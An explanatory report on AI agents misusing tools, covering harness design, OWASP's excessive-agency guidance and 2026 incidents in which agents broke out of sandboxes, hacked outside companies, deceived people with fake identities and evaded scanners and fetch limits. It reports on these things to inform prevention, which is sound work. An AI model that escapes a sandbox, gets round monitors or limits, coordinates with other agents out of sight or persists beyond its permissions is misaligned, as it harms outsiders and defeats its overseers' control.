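# Preventing misuse of tools by AI agents during testing and deployment

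## What is tool misuse by an AI agent, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result, until the task ends. It acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, a database or an e-mail account. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and sort records, and the laboratories that build the models put them through very large numbers of tests. Tool misuse is an agent's use of a tool or system outside its scope, which is the set of targets, data and actions that the people responsible have authorised for the task. It can result from error, persistence or outside manipulation. For example, an agent may delete records that a company still needs or send a file to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which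 an agent got into the systems of a real organisation during a test.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness turns it into an agent. The harness is ordinary software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies. A tool call is one request by the model to use a tool, with the values it supplies, such as a command or an address. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

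The harness first builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns text. If that text is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. If the text is an ordinary reply, the user sees it and the turn ends. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

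The model does not access the database or the mail server directly. Every action passes through software that people can change, so there are many places to stop an action.

### A delete command on its way to the database

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to tidy the customer database, meaning that it should fix duplicates and misspelt names. The agent first calls a tool to list when each customer last placed an order. The result shows several thousand customers with no order in three years, and the model then outputs a command to delete them, even though some still have active contracts.

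The model's developer has the earliest chance to prevent this, long before the manager types anything, and can train the model to prefer steps that can be undone or to ask before it deletes. The next chance is the prompt, where the company might tell the agent to mark old customers as inactive and never to remove one. Training and instructions both affect what the model writes, but neither can stop a command it has already written.

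From then on the command is text inside the harness, where other software can process it. A permission check compares the tool call with a list of what the agent may do. It could, for example, allow reading and refuse deletion. The system that receives the request can run such a check as well. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers to enforce authorisation there and not to rely on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed.

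The database also requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies a program to another system and determines what the program may do there. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant only to read data connects under an identity that can also update, insert and delete. If the manager's agent had no right to delete, its delete command would return an error, whatever led the model to write it. This is least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Those permissions can't be cut below what the task requires, though. This agent must be able to update records to tidy them, so it could still overwrite every telephone number with a blank.

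A network limit controls which machines the agent can reach. Developers often run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside it. The connections a sandbox allows to outside systems are called its outbound network access. If the sandbox holds a copy of the customer database and has no connection to the live one, the delete command affects only the copy. If the agent has to work on the live database, that connection must be open and the network limit can't prevent the deletion, but it can still keep the agent from sending the customer list elsewhere.

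A monitor or a person can also stop misuse. A monitor is an automatic system that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or block a tool call. It should catch, for example, a mass deletion during a tidying job. The harness can also hold the command until the manager approves it. OWASP recommends approval for high-impact actions, since approving every call would be impractical when an agent can make hundreds in a turn. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which calls count as high-impact, and if deletion isn't on that list, the harness won't hold the command for the manager's approval.

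After the command has run, the damage can only be limited. A cap on deletions per minute would have kept the loss small. OWASP suggests a similar cap on outgoing mail for an assistant that reads someone's inbox, to reduce the harm from an attack that has already succeeded.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's tools, credentials and network connections determine what it can do, while people decide its scope, which is what it is authorized to do. In the example, the agent could delete any customer but was authorized, at most, to delete duplicates, and the accident consisted entirely of deletions outside that authority.

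OWASP calls too wide a gap "excessive agency" and sorts its examples under three headings. One example of excessive functionality is a document reader that can also modify and delete documents. Examples of excessive permissions include the over-powered database identity and a tool that serves one user but opens all users' files through a privileged account. An example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. This entry is from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP's separate list for agents adds a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting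 an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

An agent can misuse a tool without any malfunction. Microsoft, in a post about the OWASP list for agents, observes that a system can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because the permissions were too broad, the tool use was loosely governed or the boundaries were unclear. Unclear boundaries are awkward to deal with. "Tidy" can be read as authorising the deletion, and plenty of human assistants have read such words that way. A permission check can't settle what the manager meant, because it only enforces a written substitute for scope, such as a list of commands, tables or addresses. A substitute wider than the real scope lets misuse through, while a narrower one blocks legitimate work, and someone will probably ask the administrator to loosen it.

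### Error, manipulation and deliberate abuse

An agent can delete the wrong customers' records even when nobody is steering it towards harm. It may misread the request, or meet an obstacle and keep going when a sensible employee would have stopped to ask. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, describes how a programming agent from Replit invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames weak separation between test and live systems, tools that ran outside any sandbox, and prompts that were executed without validation.

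Attackers manipulate an agent through what it reads. In prompt injection, they plant text in an e-mail or a web page, for instance, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the manager's request and the contents of a customer's record reach the model in the same stream of text, and OWASP traces the problem to this lack of separation between data and instructions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, gives an example very close to the sales manager's. A tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to class valid records as old and begin deleting them, and the agent then uses its permitted mail tools to send the affected data outside the company. The agent never exceeds its permissions. If it holds higher privileges than the attacker, security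 engineers call it a confused deputy, because the attacker is using its authority to do what they could not do with their own.

A person may also deliberately use an agent to harm someone. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this separately from the security of agents in benign use, where the risks are attacks on the agent and accidental harm from its own misaligned actions. The distinction matters in practice because a criminal who runs his own agent also controls its harness, credentials and approval button, so he can remove most of the stopping points on the way to the database. Such abuse is not tool misuse, because the agent stays within the scope its operator gave it. An agent does leave its scope when a stranger deceives it into doing something its operator never authorised,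 as in one of OWASP's scenarios, where a customer tricks an airline's booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one.

OWASP's Tool Misuse category is narrower than the sense given at the start. In the 2025 catalogue, it covers cases in which attackers "manipulate AI agents to abuse their integrated tools" through deceptive prompts or commands, while the agent operates within its authorised permissions. Harm that an agent causes without malicious input belongs under Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors. Real incidents are harder to classify. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the Replit database incident under Rogue Agents. Its example of tool misuse is a case at Amazon, where an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the published code of the company's programming assistant, Q. The catalogue lists both incidents under Supply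 Chain Attacks. Whichever category applies, a credential without the right to delete would protect a company's customer records from both an attacker's instruction and the agent's own mistake.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Four kinds of measures can stop the delete command. Training changes the model so that it produces bad commands less often. Written rules are instructions in the agent's prompt and procedures for staff, such as a checklist for whoever sets up the agent's access. In human checks, a person approves an action beforehand or reviews it afterwards. Engineering safeguards are technical limits or automatic checks that work regardless of what the model decides and without a person's attention at the time. They include the permission check, the credential, the network limit and the monitor.

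OWASP's catalogue recommends addressing misaligned behaviour by training models to refuse harmful tasks, enforcing policy restrictions, requiring human confirmation for high-risk actions, and logging and monitoring. For the narrower category of tool misuse, it recommends mainly engineering controls: verifying access before a tool runs, limiting the rate of use, watching for unusual patterns, and keeping execution logs. These recommendations come from practitioners and don't measure how well any of the remedies works.

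The safeguards differ most in what has to go wrong before they fail. Training and instructions both depend on the model's next output, so a single misreading of "old" or a single planted sentence can defeat both. Withholding permission to delete still works in either case, but it depends on whoever set up the database account, and people make mistakes too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the agents in Anthropic's test incidents had internet access because of how the testing environment was configured. Which kind of safeguard works best therefore depends on how often each fails in practice.

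Monitors count as engineering safeguards because they run automatically and the agent has no say in whether they run. They fit the category less neatly than credentials do, because a credential either includes the right to delete or lacks it, while a monitor has to judge each call. Like any classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes), it lets some harmful calls through and stops some harmless ones. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless calls, an agent that makes 300 harmless calls in a turn will set off about three false alarms. If each alarm goes to an employee, the check is no longer automatic and depends on someone worn down by false alarms. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces the alarms but lets more misuse through.

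### Why testing differs from deployment

A deployed agent is meant to work on real systems. The manager's agent needs access to the customer database to do its job, and its safety depends largely on how narrow that access is. A test usually doesn't require access to real systems. The targets are supposed to be imitations inside a sandbox, and as long as the sandbox is secure, the agent can do anything to them without affecting real systems.

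Testers may also deliberately remove the refusals and filters used in a model's public version, because these would hide what the underlying model can do. Axios reports that Anthropic was evaluating models with reduced safeguards when the incidents happened, and that, according to the company, the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Even if that is right, safeguards on public models do not protect an outside organisation that a test reaches by accident. When testers remove refusals and filters, safety depends much more on the sandbox and the staff who configure it.

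Tasks in testing also differ from those in deployment. Testers choose hard tasks to find a model's limits, and hard tasks give an agent more obstacles to keep trying to get past. An office agent that starts guessing passwords is plainly outside its scope, but an agent in a cybersecurity test may have been assigned to break into a computer. Whether its password guessing is authorised then depends only on whose computer it is.

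Agents also run so many times that even rare behaviour can occur repeatedly. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, from cybersecurity tests, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from the environments in which it trains its models. If an agent did something dangerous once in 50,000 runs, an office that used it twenty times a day would wait almost seven years, on average, to see it happen, but it would happen about three times in 141,000 runs.

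## How did agents in cybersecurity tests reach real systems?

Agents under test reached real organisations' systems in three ways in 2026. Some of Anthropic's tests had an unintended internet connection. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some used it against third parties.

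In each test, the agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of secret data that it could get only by breaking into a computer or exploiting a flaw in a program. The agents therefore had permission to attack, but only inside the test. The testers also ran the models with reduced safeguards.

### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic found four incidents, all in test environments built by one outside partner, Irregular. In its prompts, Anthropic told the agent that it had no internet access but did not say which systems were in scope. According to Anthropic's July report, the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so machines in the tests had a live internet connection and neither company knew. The agents did not need to break any barrier to reach the internet.

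In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, the models still had their safety training, though Anthropic sometimes tests versions without it. Anthropic had left out only the classifiers and monitoring that it adds for the public. Safety training was therefore the only remaining safeguard once the connection was open, and it did not stop the agents from reaching outside systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four incidents, which comprise seven runs by four models. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and each agent worked alone.

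Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. In all four runs, the agent made no progress against its assigned target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found. Anthropic added in September that, in the most aggressive run, the agent also downloaded all the users' e-mail addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. The agent's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in every run, though in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped an attack because the target was real, and in the most aggressive run it stopped only when the company's system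 no longer responded.

In a single run, Claude Mythos 5 caused more widespread harm. The agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, because it expected the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. Even so, one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that vendor's live database.

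Early in that run, the agent reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners began installing the package, the agent assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

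A research model that Anthropic had built for internal use lost its target partway through its run because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The agent went looking for the machine and reached the public internet. After long testing, it wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica, and it scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. It then broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling a machine remotely. Late in the run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

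The remaining incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command to end it failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness, and the agent tried seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for the flag. It got into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. In its reasoning, it almost never considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise. The run ended when the agent used up its text allowance.

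In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models it then knew about was the one that stopped. This was weak evidence because it came from a single run, and the same model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of later replays from that point. Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. It had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the agents believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the agents' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

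Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed the agent could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. To save time, Anthropic had given the search to an agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

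So far, this account comes only from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, and it initially runs for eight weeks, so the work could easily continue into November. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic also opened its internal systems to METR's researchers in October for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by late October.

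### A sandbox that agents broke out of

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents, and they did get past a barrier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in an internal test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

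OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that keep its public models from high-risk cyber activity. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. On many of its training runs, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not use them on this test. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the activity. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, carried out a smaller share.

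OpenAI did not intend the agents to have open internet access or to communicate with one another. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI's sandboxes let them reach one internal service, which fetched packages from the internet for them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet themselves, and they also used the service to post messages for one another.

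On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 4 July, their activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. Some staff had seen warning signs as early as May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board.

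Once online, agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks. They entered its systems between 11 and 13 July, using credentials left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. An agent had also broken into a customer's application hosted on Modal, a cloud company.

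By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of machines that supported the test environments. OpenAI reports that this did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. From early in its response, OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings.

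METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and published their report in August. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack, so about 500 used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI quotes reasoning in which a few agents rejected the attack as unethical, but some of the 500 may have just read a message and returned to their own task, rather than refused.

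The message board made the breach worse because it let agents share what they found. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, so every other agent on the board could use them. In Anthropic's incidents, an agent that got into an outside system could not pass its discovery to the others.

OpenAI's case also makes it harder to simply prefer engineering safeguards. Its sandbox was an engineering safeguard that OpenAI had tested, but it failed at the service OpenAI had connected to it so that agents could do useful work. Closing the known flaws did not help for long because the agents found another.

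### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. The agents could reach real systems because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

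AISI had set no limits on what its agents did to outsiders. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. Its staff had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by AISI's own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

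Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run something harmful. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

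Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs helped one another, but here they did so on a public website.

AISI's security staff stopped the tests on 28 July after an alert about unusual data leaving one of the machines. AISI's October follow-up (AISI, 2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, describes the same actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions are fair. Nobody is known to have lost data or had a computer infected, but strangers who had never agreed to take part in a test had to deal with deceptive messages and a hostile piece of code. The outcome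 depended on their alertness, and AISI concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several instances.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from these cases, and the raw proportions vary widely. Agents overstepped in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's July search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search found seven in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million.

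The figures differ so much because they cover different kinds of runs. Every AISI agent had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which it believed the agent could have had access, and it has not published how many did. If 600 did, for example, the rate among those 600 would be one in 100. In many of the 481 million transcripts, the agent had no instruction to attack anything.

AISI's rate is less reliable than it might look beside the other two, because its runs were not independent. Later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. In a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope. The results for individual models are even less reliable. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, which suggests a real difference between them. The other five models overstepped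 in none of their 44 combined runs, but that is only about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps one time in ten would complete nine runs without overstepping almost 40 per cent of the time.

The number of self-reported cases also depends on which laboratories search their transcripts and how thoroughly. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. When it notified the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. A laboratory that never searched might therefore never learn of a similar incident, and outsiders could not tell whether it had no incidents or had not looked. METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own tests and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) mentions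 a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark, so the problem is probably not confined to the testers that have reported most fully.

The organisations that report incidents also decide what counts as one. Anthropic said it found nothing else "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder cases. OpenAI's breach could count as one incident or as 700 agents acting outside their scope. The known cases are therefore best treated as a minimum. They also come from tests in which agents were told to attack something, and AISI warns that it cannot yet judge how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

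### The cases side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI intended to keep their agents off the open internet. AISI did not, so no technical barrier prevented its agents from reaching the public.

| Case | Intended boundary | What failed | Outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | No internet access | An unnoticed live connection; a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Theft of credentials and user data; deletion of a user's account |
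| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | No internet access | An unnoticed live connection | Malicious package on 15 outside systems; entry to a security vendor's database |
| Anthropic, internal research model (one run) | No internet access | An unnoticed live connection; the assigned target had shut down | Break-in at one company, with downloads of files |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | No internet access | An unnoticed live connection; the command for ending the task did not work | Administrator access to an outsider's machine; exposure of one person's information |
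| OpenAI, internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 700 agents) | No open internet access; no contact between agents | Unknown flaws in the service that supplied software packages | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; loss of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (10 of 122 runs) | Separation from AISI's own systems, with the internet open | The separation held, but nothing limited what agents did to outsiders | Deceptive messages to real people; a maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no lasting harm |

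## How do agents overstep in ordinary tasks?

Agents also exceed their scope during the ordinary work companies want them for, such as filling in forms, looking up figures and writing code. Most of the known cases did far less damage than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

After searching its transcripts for incidents as serious as those break-ins, Anthropic looked for milder ones, in which an agent had used a real website or system in a way the company had not intended. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers tests and the company's own use of its Claude models and groups the behaviour into four categories.

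One way agents overstep is by exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to complete the calculation there. The agent was only trying to finish its task, but nobody had given it permission to run commands on that machine.

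Agents have also submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. The agent submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another test, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form.

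PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a US State Department official confirmed a similar case, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic did not name the agencies in its own report, so it is unclear whether these applications are among the cases it describes.

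Agents can also overstep by getting data that a website keeps behind a fee or an access token, a kind of credential. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5, working for one of Anthropic's researchers, used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data without paying. This appears to be the case Anthropic confirmed on 25 October. Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* quotes the company's statement that Claude did not enter Georgia's voter registration system or change any voting records. The agent was collecting vote totals for a statistics project and requested the token "without being asked to", as an Anthropic spokesperson put it in IBTimes UK's *Claude Bypassed a Paywall to Access US Election Data*. A Georgia official confirmed that the information was publicly accessible, so the state probably lost at most a fee.

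The remaining category concerns limits on Claude's fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. An agent can leak a company's data by writing it into a web address, because whoever runs the website can see the addresses that visitors request. To reduce that risk, Anthropic lets Claude fetch only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. Some of its fetch tools also limit the length of an address. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around the length limit by using free link shorteners. Anthropic knows of no customer data involved in any of the reported cases, but these models had bypassed a limit that exists partly to protect against prompt injection.

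Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. That seems right about the outcomes, although Anthropic is judging its own models, and the organisations that received the forms deserve some credit for the limited impact. The behaviour could easily arise in ordinary use. The Georgia case came from a researcher's own work, and Anthropic notes that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which customers also give to agents.

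### When the intended route fails

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". As Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the company means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. At the university the tool returned an error, in the form-filling test the practice copy was unavailable, and in Georgia the data cost money. Each time, the agent found another way to the same result, whereas an employee would probably have e-mailed somebody about the problem.

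OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a model the company designed to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one task, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover those solutions from the system that scored the task. When a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential, the agent disguised the credential and openly told the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. An agent can therefore overstep without hiding it from the user, who may be able to catch it by reading the agent's comments.

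In September, it emerged that an OpenAI agent doing research had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes this as the hacking of a national healthcare database. The agent was seeking information in restricted files, so the case probably resembles the one in Georgia, though ITPro does not explain what the agent had tried first. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents acted unexpectedly on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

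### When the agent misreads its instructions

An agent can also overstep while trying to follow instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction also covered notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have made a similar mistake with its form. It was told to stop before the last step, but it was wrong about which step was last.

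Agents can also overstep when instructions from two sources conflict. OpenAI tested its long-running model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a flaw in it and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had failed to find a flaw and given up on the GitHub submission.

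In the GitHub case, the model therefore misread an instruction and then persisted after it was blocked. If it had accepted the block, its wrong choice between two sets of instructions would have had no effect outside OpenAI. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new training method and begun to use it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This seems to have harmed nobody, and the contest gained a better method. Still, OpenAI could not take back what its agent had published, and if the agent had published a confidential document, the leak would have been serious.

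### When permissions are wider than the task

In July 2025, the Replit agent in OWASP's catalogue deleted a live database during a declared freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent still had permission to delete the data, so the freeze was evidently only an instruction. A read-only database account would have prevented the deletion.

The false police tip came from a test with very loose limits. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July, the agent reached a site where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The agent left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

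According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, and no one had authorised or forbidden a false report to the police. Such gaps are likely when a task covers random web pages, because whoever writes the instructions can't know which forms the agent will find.

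Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the agent was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, since a false tip did not help the agent with its task. The agent's intent made little difference to the police, who received the same invented statement either way. The site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and Anthropic found it 72 days later. Search Engine Journal quotes the police department as saying that its safeguards limited the impact but did not make the matter less serious.

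In some smaller cases at OpenAI, the effects also depended on how much access the agent had. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its long-running model, then replayed some internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, an agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines for no good reason. It got into its own user's machines but tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, an agent whose commands kept hanging tried to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but if it had worked, the agent's permissions would have determined how many processes it stopped.

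### When planted text redirects the agent

Prompt injection can make an agent overstep even when the request is clear and nothing blocks the task. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports on a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Anthropic's programming agent. Rehberger asked the agent to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of his attempts. Anthropic told him that the agent was working as designed.

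The user's request in this demonstration was as ordinary as any in Anthropic's October report, but the agent overstepped for a different reason. At the university, in Georgia and in the speedrun, the agent was still trying to complete its user's task, whereas here an outsider gave it a new goal. Clearer instructions from the user would therefore probably help less than they would with the Slack message or the police tip.

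The 80 per cent figure is the best result of an expert who was trying to make the attack work, not a rate for ordinary use. An ordinary user's risk also depends on how often an agent reads a hostile page. But Rehberger's result does mean that an agent can't be relied on to ignore such a page when it reads one.

### Measured rates in real use

There are few published figures on how often agents overstep in real use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives some results from the company's automatic monitoring. The monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000.

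Even these low rates can add up, because a completion usually means a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of those in one turn. An agent that needs 300 completions per turn and circumvents a restriction in one completion out of 10,000 would do so in about 3 per cent of turns if the cases were spread evenly. A company that runs 1,000 such turns a day would then see about 30 cases. The true share of turns is probably lower, because Anthropic's figure is an upper limit and a persistent agent may try several times in the same turn. But it could also be higher, because monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

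Tests produce much higher figures. In one set of programming tests described in the same notes, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48 per cent. Anthropic began these tests with a prefill, an opening that testers write in advance and the model has to continue. Because Anthropic constructed these situations, the results don't show how often an agent would get into one by itself.

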